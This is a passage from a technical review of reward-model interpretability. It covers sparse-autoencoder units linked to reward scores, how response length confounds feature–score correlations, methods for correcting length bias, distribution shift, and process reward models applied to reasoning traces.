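These experiments show that the units can identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. They don't show that the original reward model's score depends on the units, because Shi and colleagues changed the training data, not the model's activations. In a small additional test, they multiplied one unit's activation by 5. The unit responds to refusals and discouragement of violence. The average score of chosen responses rose by 1.04 points on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 chat pairs, so the score does depend on that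 unit, at least when its activation is unusually high.

The names of the units are less reliable. GPT-4o and human raters gave the same safety rating to over 80% of 500 randomly selected units, but the rating doesn't distinguish a unit for harmful content from one for avoiding it. Unit 11702 is titled "harmful or unsafe content", but its GPT-4o and human descriptions are both about avoiding harm. In one of its example pairs, the rejected response refuses to give tips for a move in a video game. The unit may well detect refusals, including unnecessary ones, and labelers may have rejected those responses for being unhelpful.

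### A reward head on the units

Zhang and colleagues build the autoencoder into the reward model. Their model, SARM, keeps the lower half of a language model, passes the last token's hidden state through the encoder, and computes the score directly from the activations:

r = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

The weights vᵢ replace w·dᵢ. With no later layers and no reconstruction error, each unit contributes exactly aᵢvᵢ to the score. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, so the design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

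High accuracy is not evidence that the units are meaningful, though. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the model still scored 68.4, higher than ArmoRM's 66.5. The training procedure may also cause a problem, because they freeze the encoder but continue to train the layers below it, so the hidden states can drift away from those on which the encoder learned its units. They sensibly have GPT-4o describe the units only after this training.

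Some of the labels still look doubtful. One unit with a positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations", but one of its three example texts is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." We know exactly how many points this unit adds to a response's score, but it may be adding them for a polite ending. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training does not guarantee that units will match human concepts.

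They also tested whether changing one weight could adjust the model's preferences. They chose the unit most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight, vᵢ, by a constant. The scores of safe responses to safety prompts rose clearly, and other scores hardly changed. Much of this follows from the formula, since changing vᵢ can only affect responses on which unit i is active. But the result also shows that the unit was seldom active on other responses.

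### Learned directions and random ones

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, provide a more direct test of what the learned directions add. They start from an ordinary language model, Gemma-2-9B-it, and leave its weights unchanged. They select the 128 units that are active more often on preferred responses and the 128 active more often on rejected ones, project the hidden state onto those 256 directions, and train a small network to turn the projections into a score. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that each kind of input ranked correctly, on two safety datasets and one about truthfulness:

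| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections on selected unit directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Projections on random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the selected units | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Selected directions beat random ones by only 1.4 to 2.9 points, and the whole hidden state did at least as well as either. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the hidden state, and almost any 256 projections would preserve most of it. But when Liu and colleagues used the scores to filter data for training a language model, the selected directions beat the whole hidden state by 0.3 to 1.2 points. They attribute this to better performance on unfamiliar responses, but differences this small could be noise.

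The units' names were also only partly informative. For TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues connect only four of the top ten units to judging whether a statement is correct, including those named "Negation or disagreement" and "Concluding or summarizing statements".

### Correlated, incomplete and split units

Replacing coordinates with units doesn't remove the main problem with interpreting a correlation. In SARM, the covariance between unit i and the score is

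Cov(aᵢ, r) = v₁Cov(aᵢ, a₁) + v₂Cov(aᵢ, a₂) + …

which has the same form as the formula for coordinates at the reward head. Sparse units can still be strongly correlated, as the four "thank you" units in GPT-J presumably are. If only one of them affected the score, the other three would correlate with it too.

Reconstruction error is a further concern for an autoencoder attached to an existing reward model. Training minimises the error over the whole hidden state, but the score depends on a single direction, w. If the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, w would account for 0.02% of it, so an autoencoder could reproduce 99% of the variance and still lose everything that determines the score. Riggs and Brinkmann's autoencoder for layer 20 reconstructed hidden states poorly, and they suggest adding differences in reward to the training loss. A simple check is to replace h with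 its reconstruction ĥ, run the rest of the model, and correlate the new scores with the original ones within prompts. A low correlation would mean the units leave out much of what the score depends on.

An autoencoder can also split one concept across several units. Suppose 4% of responses contain a web address, which lowers the score by three points, and the score again has a standard deviation of 2. A single on-off unit for web addresses would have a correlation of −0.29 with the score. If four units each covered a different quarter of the addresses, each correlation would be only about −0.15. Riggs and Brinkmann found a similar case with repeated text, where ablating one unit left some of the penalty in place. They then found a second unit, for punctuation after repeated text, and ablating both made the scores of three of the four test responses about equal. The cosine between the two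 units' directions was only 0.14, so a search for near-duplicates could easily have missed the second one.

Researchers can test a unit's label by using it to make predictions. Marks and colleagues describe a method in which GPT-4 writes a description of a unit, then uses it to predict how active the unit will be on each token. GPT-4's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For SARM's "Ethical considerations" unit, one could also write responses that discuss ethics and end abruptly, and others that avoid ethics and end by inviting more questions. If the unit were active mainly on the second group, it would need a different name, but renaming it would not change its contribution to any reward score.

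## How much of the correlation is due to response length?

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a unit for giving examples, and its activation correlates with the reward score. Longer responses tend to contain more examples. If the reward model scores longer responses higher for some other reason, the unit's activation will correlate with the score even if examples have no effect on the score. Any trait that affects both the unit's activation and the score can produce such a correlation, but length is the best studied, partly because it is easy to measure.

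### Length in the hidden state and in the score

The last token's hidden state can carry a lot of information about length, because attention gives it access to the whole response and the tokens' positions. Fein and colleagues tested this on verbose and concise correct answers to school maths problems. A linear classifier on the final-layer hidden states ranked a random verbose answer above a random concise one 84% of the time for an older reward model, and over 99% of the time for four newer ones. The verbose answers also differed in style, so the classifier may have detected wordiness rather than length.

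Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence about scores in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to questions, compared by people), Stack (technical answers, compared by upvotes) and RLCD (artificially generated dialogues). For each prompt, they then sampled eight responses and correlated their lengths with their scores. They also trained new reward models on data balanced so that the longer response was preferred about as often as the shorter one.

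| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Length-score correlation, standard training | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length-score correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs, standard training | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

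The reward models strongly favoured longer responses, although the datasets favoured them only mildly. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this is because length is easy to learn. The longer response was preferred in most of the pairs on which a model was most confident, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter response was preferred. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also reported a strong correlation between length and score over 4,000 responses for a reward model trained on a different dataset.

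Developers have since curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues measured within-prompt correlations between length and score for five reward models. For the four newer models, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.13 on AlpacaEval (general instructions) and from −0.02 to 0.03 on GSM8K (school maths problems). The fifth model, from 2023, reached only 0.17 and 0.30 on the same two sets, so some of the drop since 2023 probably comes from using different prompts and responses.

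The direction of the effect is no longer predictable either. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained language models on rewards from a learned critic that favoured short responses. Responses became 35.2% shorter during training without any correction for length, and 33.6% longer with the full correction. Researchers therefore have to measure how length relates to score for the particular reward model and responses they are studying.

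### Partial correlation

Let f, r and ℓ be the feature, the score and the length. Subtract each prompt's averages from all three, then standardise them. The best linear prediction of the feature from length is ρ_fℓ·ℓ, where ρ_fℓ is their correlation, and the best prediction of the score is ρ_rℓ·ℓ. Subtracting these predictions leaves two residuals:

f − ρ_fℓ·ℓ and r − ρ_rℓ·ℓ

Their covariance is ρ_fr − ρ_fℓρ_rℓ, and their variances are 1 − ρ_fℓ² and 1 − ρ_rℓ². The partial correlation is the correlation between the residuals:

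(ρ_fr − ρ_fℓρ_rℓ) / √((1 − ρ_fℓ²)(1 − ρ_rℓ²))

Suppose the feature correlates at 0.6 with the score and 0.8 with length, and the score correlates at 0.6 with length. The partial correlation between the feature and the score, controlling for length, is (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. Length alone accounts for 36% of the variance in the score, and adding the feature raises this to only 40%.

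The product ρ_fℓρ_rℓ, which is 0.48 here, is the correlation we would see if the feature and the score had nothing in common except length. Its absolute value can't exceed that of ρ_rℓ, so if a reward model's scores correlate at 0.13 with length, a linear effect of length can produce a correlation of at most 0.13 between the scores and any feature. For the WebGPT model from 2023, the limit is 0.72. However, the published figures are averages over prompts. If a reward model favoured long answers to half the prompts and short answers to the other half, the average could be near zero even though length mattered a lot for every prompt.

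Controlling for length can also raise a correlation. If the score in the example correlated at 0.1 with length instead of 0.6, the partial correlation would be 0.87. Length would explain most of the variance in the feature but little of the variance in the score, so removing the effect of length would leave a much better predictor.

### What regression, matching and rewriting miss

Partial correlation removes only a straight-line relation with length. Suppose five responses have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens and score 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. A feature whose values equal these scores is completely determined by length, but its linear correlation with length is zero. Its partial correlation with the score is therefore 1, the same as the raw correlation. Adding the square of length to the regression would fix this case, and a flexible curve would handle most others.

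Regression also depends on measuring length in the right units. The reward model processes tokens, but researchers often count characters or words. Suppose a feature correlates with token count at 0.8, the score correlates with token count at 0.6, and the feature and score are otherwise unrelated. Their raw correlation is then 0.48, and controlling for token count reduces it to zero. Controlling instead for a character count that correlates with token count at 0.9, and is otherwise unrelated to the feature and score, would leave a partial correlation of 0.16.

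Matching compares responses of about the same length, which avoids assumptions about how reward scores vary with length. Singhal and colleagues grouped responses into 20-token buckets to study what reinforcement learning had changed. On WebGPT, training lengthened responses from 100 to 230 tokens on average and raised their reward scores, but only 2% of the gain remained when they compared responses in the same bucket. When they trained the model with a reward based only on length, simulated judges preferred its responses to the starting model's 56% of the time, nearly as often as when they trained it with the learned reward model (58%).

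Matching on length discards data. In the running example, each prompt has 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. If lengths within a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 tokens, about 7% of pairs differ by less than 10 tokens. That leaves roughly 4,200 of the 60,000 pairs, which is enough for an overall estimate, but few of them will include very long or very short responses.

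Controlling for length by regression or matching does not fully control for formatting. Longer responses tend to have more headings and bullet points, but two responses of 300 tokens can still differ in both. If a reward model gives higher scores to responses with bullet points, a feature that detects bullet points will keep part of its correlation with reward after either correction. A researcher can add counts of formatting elements to the regression, but only for the elements they think of.

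A third approach is to write the same answer at two lengths and compare the scores. The researcher controls the length, so there is no need to guess why some responses were longer. But it is hard to keep everything else the same. Fein and colleagues had a language model rewrite solutions with more explanation, more detail at each step and additional context. The rewrites were meant to keep the final answer, but they changed the rest of the content, and a rewrite can introduce new mistakes. Repeating sentences would add length without adding content, but the reward model that Riggs and Brinkmann studied gave lower scores to repeated text, so a low score might be due to the repetition rather than the length.

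### Correcting the score for length

Several methods try to remove the effect of length from the reward score itself. The simplest subtracts a fixed penalty per token or character. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that no fixed penalty can be right throughout reinforcement learning, because the relation between reward and length changes as the chatbot's responses change.

Their alternative is to train a reward model with two heads on the same hidden state. The sum of the two outputs has to predict which response people preferred. An extra term in the loss is

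|ρ(quality output, length)| − ρ(length output, length)

which is lowest, at −1, when the length output correlates perfectly with length and the quality output doesn't correlate with it at all. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the length head. Chatbots trained on the quality output got better evaluations at a given response length than those trained with a length penalty. But the loss only targets linear correlation, so the quality output could still depend on length along a curve.

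One of ArmoRM's 19 objectives measures verbosity. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced the model, subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other objectives, with each multiple set so that the adjusted objective has no Spearman correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. On responses with a different mix of lengths and qualities, the same multiples may correct too much or too little.

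In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct the scores of an existing reward model without retraining it. They assume that each score is a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias at a given length, they fit a smooth curve through the scores of responses with similar lengths, then subtract it. For example, if responses of about 1,000 characters average 2.0 and those of about 2,000 average 2.6, the longer response in a pair loses 0.6 points relative to the shorter one. This correction raised the average score of 33 reward models on RewardBench by 3.11 points. The method can handle a nonlinear relationship between length and score, and they also applied it to markdown formatting. However, it assumes that longer responses are on average no better than shorter ones, so it counts any real difference in quality as bias.

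The curve also pools responses to different prompts. Fein and colleagues found that this calibration nearly eliminated the pooled correlation with length but not the within-prompt one. On AlpacaEval, it pushed the within-prompt correlation below zero for all four newer models, to as low as −0.23. On GSM8K, it raised the four models' within-prompt correlations from between −0.02 and 0.03 to between 0.07 and 0.15. Using one of these models' calibrated scores instead of its original scores to choose among 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

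Removing the preference for length can also strengthen the influence of other traits. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot on scores from a Skywork reward model minus a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41% and the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models tend to score lower anyway. So a score that no longer depends on length doesn't necessarily track quality more closely.

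### Null-space projection

Fein and colleagues instead remove a direction for length from the hidden state. For each GSM8K problem, they sampled solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words. They then had the model rewrite the correct one at greater length, to an average of 477 words. They took the last hidden state of each correct answer, subtracted the mean for the concise answers from the mean for the verbose ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is a direction p. Null-space projection removes the component of a hidden state along p:

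h′ = h − (p·h)p

Substituting h′ into the reward head gives

r′ = r − (p·h)(w·p)

The change in the score therefore depends on the size of the response's hidden-state component along p and on w·p, the weight the head gives to that direction. The projection doesn't change the score if w and p are perpendicular, and it raises the scores of long responses if w·p is negative.

In the toy model from the first section, w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8). Suppose p = (0.6, 0, 0.8), so w·p is 1.24. The response that scored 2.0 has h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) and p·h = 1.9, so removing its component along p lowers its score by 1.24 × 1.9 = 2.36, to −0.36. The response that scored 0.5 has h = (1.0, −0.6, −0.75) and p·h = 0, so its score stays the same. The first response had ranked higher only because of its component along p.

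When applied just before the reward head, the projection gives the verbose and concise groups the same mean hidden state on the answers used to compute p, so the reward head gives both groups the same average score. The averages may differ on other responses. They may also differ if the projection is applied at layer 24, because later attention layers could recover the length from other tokens.

Fein and colleagues tested how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one when the correct answer was concise and when it was verbose. They also measured the Spearman correlation between length and score over all the responses in RewardBench 2. The arrows show the change after projection:

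| Reward model | Concise correct answer preferred (%) | Verbose correct answer preferred (%) | Correlation on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 0.611 → 0.067 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 0.369 → 0.441 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 0.267 → 0.305 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 0.296 → 0.305 |
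| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 0.465 → 0.496 |

The DeBERTa model failed to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and its 83.7% on verbose answers was due almost entirely to their verbosity. The four newer models had the opposite bias and favored the correct answer less often when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove length bias from these models had over-corrected. The projection removed most of the gap for three of them but had little effect on the Skywork Llama model.

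The four newer models penalised verbose maths answers, but the last column shows that their scores on RewardBench 2 rose with length and that the projection made this correlation slightly stronger. Fein and colleagues reasonably consider this a success, because the projection was supposed to raise the scores of long responses in models that had over-corrected. But if a stronger correlation can count as a success, the correlation is a poor measure of length bias here. RewardBench 2 pools different prompts, and its longer responses may simply be better or answer prompts that tend to get higher scores, so the correlation can be positive even if the reward model penalises extra words. Only the AllenAI model's increase was clearly significant. For the Skywork Llama model, the paper gives an estimate of 0.305 but a 95% interval of 0.256 to 0.298, which excludes it, so at least one of those numbers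 must be wrong.

Fein and colleagues also tested the projection on 64 responses per prompt from a small language model. For AlpacaEval they built a new direction from the longest and shortest responses to a separate set of prompts. For GSM8K they fitted the direction on 512 problems and tested it on 807. The correlations in this table are within-prompt:

| Reward model | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Correlation, GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy, best of 64 (%) |
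|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 0.297 → −0.005 | 32.8 → 36.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 0.030 → 0.001 | 71.5 → 71.3 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 0.022 → −0.007 | 68.3 → 68.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | −0.005 → −0.008 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | −0.024 → −0.013 | 65.8 → 65.7 |
| Average (absolute values for correlations) | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.076 → 0.007 | 62.1 → 62.8 |

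The AlpacaEval correlations moved towards zero for all five models. On GSM8K, most of the average improvement comes from DeBERTa. The other four models started with an average correlation of only 0.02, so there was little to remove, and their accuracy hardly changed.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues show that the loss is statistically smaller than 5 points, but this margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The AllenAI model lost 1.9 points. On AlpacaEval, its choices after projection won only 46.2% of comparisons with its original choices, even though the judging adjusted for length and the correlation had moved closer to zero. For the other four models, the win rate was between 51.5% and 54.4%.

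An alternative to null-space projection is to modify individual neurons in the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does this for neurons whose activations track length or other unwanted traits, and uses 500 benchmark examples to decide how many to change. Removing a single direction is simpler, but it works only if that direction captures most of the trait. Fein and colleagues had much less success with the tendency to favour agreement with the user.

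### When controlling for length removes quality

The main objection to all these corrections is that a thorough answer is usually longer than a superficial one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes its own correction, acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for long ones. If a prompt asks for a 1,000-word essay, length is part of the response's quality.

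Whether to control for length depends on what causes what. Let "property" be whatever the feature tracks, such as thoroughness or the number of examples:

```
Common cause:   property ← length → score
Intermediate:   property → length → score
By-product:     length ← property → score
```

When length is a common cause of the property and the score, and the property itself doesn't affect the score, the correlation between them is misleading. The property might be the number of commas, for example, since longer responses have more. Suppose length correlates at 0.8 with the property and 0.75 with the score. The raw correlation between property and score is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The partial correlation controlling for length is 0, which is correct because the property has no effect on the score.

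When length is an intermediate step, thoroughness makes a response longer and the extra length raises its score. With the same two correlations, the raw correlation is again 0.6 and the partial correlation is again 0. Asking for more thorough responses would still raise the score, so it would be wrong to conclude from the partial correlation that thoroughness has no effect. The partial correlation shows only that thoroughness has no effect apart from length. No statistical test on these three correlations can distinguish this case from the previous one, because their values are the same in both.

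When length is a by-product of thoroughness, thoroughness affects the reward model's score directly and length does not. Suppose thoroughness correlates at 0.6 with the score and 0.8 with length. The score then correlates at 0.48 with length, and controlling for length reduces the correlation between thoroughness and the score from 0.6 to 0.41, even though length has no effect on the score.

Some evidence suggests that strong corrections remove useful information. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that a strong correction during training minimised the correlation with the unwanted trait but also caused a large drop in accuracy on RewardBench. Singhal and colleagues' reward models lost between 7 and 9 points of accuracy when the data was balanced. Neither result proves that length was part of quality. Balancing also discarded training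 pairs, and the held-out pairs may have contained the same preference for length, in which case a model that ignored length would agree with them less often.

Length can also correlate with other properties of a response. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who described personal conflicts and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Removing the effect of length from a feature that detects such responses would therefore also remove a little of what the feature is supposed to detect.

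A researcher can decide which diagram applies by varying length and thoroughness separately. One set of pairs would add words without adding information, for example by replacing short phrases with longer equivalents. Another would replace vague sentences with specific ones while keeping the token count the same. If only the wordier versions score higher, thoroughness raises the score only through length. If only the more specific versions score higher, length is a by-product of thoroughness and the raw correlation is the better guide. Fein and colleagues' design does this only partly, because it holds the correctness of the final answer fixed but lets the amount of explanation change with length.

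## Does the correlation hold for responses from a different source?

Any correlation between a feature and the reward score can hold on one set of responses and not on another, just as several of the length corrections in the last section worked on one set and not on another. The correlation depends on both the reward model's weights and the covariance matrix Σ. In the running example, a single language model wrote all 8,000 responses. If another language model writes the next 8,000, the weights stay the same but Σ changes, so the correlation can change too.

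### A narrower range of scores

The simplest change is in how much the scores vary. Standardise the feature f and the score r, and suppose that f = ρr + e, where ρ is their correlation and e is noise with a variance of 1 − ρ². On a new set of responses, the score has a standard deviation of u instead of 1, but the slope and the noise stay the same. The covariance is then ρu², the variance of the feature is ρ²u² + 1 − ρ², and the new correlation is

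ρ′ = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

With ρ = 0.8 and u = 0.3, this is 0.24 / √(0.36 + 0.0576), or about 0.37. A wider range has the opposite effect:

| Original correlation | u = 2 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Filtering narrows the range of scores. If scores are normally distributed and a developer keeps only the top 30%, the standard deviation falls to 51% of its former value, and a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.57. Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range. Late in training, the responses to a prompt become more alike, and reward models often give them all nearly identical scores, according to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. The range also depends on which language model writes the responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025)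 prove that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's likely responses and almost the same score to all of another's.

R squared can fall much further than the correlation if the researcher keeps the old probe. A probe that uses only the feature above has an R squared of 0.64 on the original responses. On new responses with u = 0.3, its R squared is −1.7, even if the mean score hasn't changed. The probe's mean squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.24, but the variance of the scores falls proportionally more, from 1 to 0.09.

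The formula only works with the standard deviations of the quantity whose range narrowed. Suppose the feature's standard deviation shrinks to 0.3 of its former value, while everything else that affects the score varies as before. The correlation again falls to 0.37, but the score's standard deviation falls only to 0.65 of its former value. A researcher who put 0.65 into the formula would expect a correlation of 0.65, and might wrongly conclude that something else had weakened the relation. Reporting the standard deviations of both the feature and the score helps avoid this mistake.

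### Features, probes and scores can fail separately

Besides range, a correlation depends on which features occur together in the responses. In the earlier example where the score depended only on citations, technical vocabulary correlated with the score at 0.9 just because it usually appeared alongside citations. If the responses came from a language model that uses technical vocabulary regardless of citations, that correlation would be zero, even with the same reward model.

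A fitted probe can stop predicting even though the hidden state still contains the information it needs. In the same example, a probe with a weight of 0.5 on each feature makes predictions that correlate at 0.97 with the score. If the two features are uncorrelated in the new responses, the correlation drops to 0.71, but refitting the probe would give the right weights and predict the score perfectly. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) describes this pattern in probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The probes did worse on unfamiliar data, especially when answers were long, but linear probes fitted separately to each kind of data still performed well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also found that probes perform poorly on long texts and on conversations of several turns.

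Finally, a feature may track the score as closely as ever on new responses while the score no longer ranks the better ones higher. Detecting this requires a separate measure of quality. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as a stand-in for human preferences and trained other reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had ranked. One trained on responses from various other language models ranked 76.2% of such pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by Pythia-2.8B, the language model they were going to train.

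Pythia's pairs were probably harder to rank, because even a reward model trained entirely on Pythia's responses ranked only 66.0% of them correctly. The remaining gap of about 7 points presumably comes from the source of the training data. When Pythia's responses replaced the others for half the training prompts, accuracy was 64.0% on Pythia's pairs and 75.8% on the others, so training on a mixture avoided most of the drop in accuracy.

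*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting language model's responses gives an inconsistent estimate for the responses the language model writes later in training. This means that collecting more of the old responses need not make the estimate correct. The paper proposes retraining the reward model periodically, with more weight on responses that the current language model is likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

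Scores don't always deteriorate on a new source. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a language-model judge on answers from four models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. Throughout the 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. However, 100 steps is a short run, and the questions had answer keys.

Evidence from training outcomes is harder to interpret. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges with higher accuracy on familiar data were not generally better for training. Distribution shift could explain this, but so could differences in how the judges were trained and whether they wrote out their reasoning.

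### A process reward model on reasoning traces

Dontsov and colleagues, whose probes of a process reward model came up earlier, were trying to explain a practical failure. They used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to guide seven language models through three sets of maths problems. At each step, the language model wrote five candidate continuations, each ending at a blank line, and the software kept the one with the highest score. Three of the seven are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, with false starts and checks, before their final answer. The table gives accuracy without and with guidance, in per cent:

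| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| **Reasoning** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
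| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

Guidance helped the standard models in all 12 cases. It lowered the reasoning models' accuracy in eight of nine cases, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. In the ninth, accuracy rose from 24% to 41.5%, the largest gain in the table. This contradicts the paper's statement that the reward model consistently fails to help reasoning models, so it is either a real exception or a mistake in the table. DeepSeekMath, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, improved on all three sets. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect that the long chains of thought cause the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

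Dontsov and colleagues fitted probes to 12,000 steps from each language model to try to explain this failure. For reasoning models, R squared was above 0.6 from the second of the reward model's 28 layers and kept rising. For standard models, it started near zero and peaked in the second half of the layers. They conclude that the reward model processes reasoning traces through "shallow pattern matching".

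### What early predictability can mean

The high R squared at layer 2 could have simpler explanations. The steps come from many problems and from different points in each solution, and their positions vary much more in reasoning traces than in NuminaMath solutions. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the NuminaMath solution has six numbered steps, while Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Llama each wrote well over a thousand tokens and checked the answer repeatedly. A step's length and position are probably easy to read from early layers, so if scores drift over a long solution, an early probe can predict them.

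A pattern roughly like the one Dontsov and colleagues found could appear even if the reward model evaluated the maths in the same way in reasoning traces and short standard solutions. Suppose a step's score is the sum of two unrelated parts, one that depends on its position and one that depends on whether its maths is right. The position part has a variance of 0.02 in reasoning traces and almost none in standard solutions. The correctness part has a variance of 0.01 in both, and only later layers compute it. A probe at layer 2 that uses only position would then have an R squared of 0.02/0.03, or 0.67, on reasoning traces and about zero on standard solutions. R squared would rise in later layers for both.

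Scores that depend on a step's position aren't necessarily flawed. Early steps often just restate the problem and are rarely wrong, so a perfect grader's scores would also vary with position.

Position also can't explain why guidance failed. The five candidates for a step all come at the same point in the same solution, so any effect of position shifts all five scores together, much as a prompt's offset does in best-of-n sampling. The probes show what predicts the score across 12,000 different steps, but guidance depends on how the reward model ranks five versions of one step. Length and formatting can differ among the five, so they could still affect the choice. Connecting the probes to the failure would require measuring R squared among candidates for the same step.

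R squared also depends on the variance of the scores. If reasoning steps have scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a probe's typical error is 0.18, R squared is 0.64. If standard steps have scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the typical error is also 0.1, R squared is zero, although the errors are smaller. Dontsov and colleagues report R squared without the variances. But low variance can't be the whole explanation, because R squared for the standard models rose in later layers, so their scores had some variation to predict.

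### The formatting units

Dontsov and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, with 32,768 units of which about 60 are active at a time. At layer 15, they compared each unit's mean activation per token on reasoning traces, A, with its mean on standard solutions, B. They kept 50 units for which A/(A + B) was above 0.7, which means the units' mean activation was more than 2.3 times as high on reasoning traces. Ten of these units responded to mathematical expressions, terms or the structure of mathematical explanations. The other 40 responded to whitespace, punctuation, Unicode characters and similar formatting.

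The units were selected on 72 comparisons between sets of texts and confirmed on another 36, with a correction for multiple tests. But all 108 comparisons pair one of nine sets of reasoning traces with one of 12 sets of standard solutions, so the confirmation reuses the texts from the selection. It can't show whether the units would distinguish the output of a reasoning model outside the study.

A more serious problem is that the selection does not use the reward score. The 50 units distinguish reasoning traces from standard solutions, which look different on the page, so it is not surprising that most of the units detect formatting. The selection would find such units whether or not the score depended on formatting. Dontsov and colleagues did not ablate any of the 50 units, so the finding that 80% respond to formatting is little evidence of what the score depends on.

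### Other tests on reasoning traces

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, used a larger reward model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, to score solutions to 1,000 problems by DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. The scores for the two models' chains of thought overlapped heavily, while the scores for their final responses separated more clearly. This suggests that the reward model does work differently on chains of thought, but Zou and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the structure of chains of thought, which revisit earlier steps, try alternatives and are less coherent than finished solutions.

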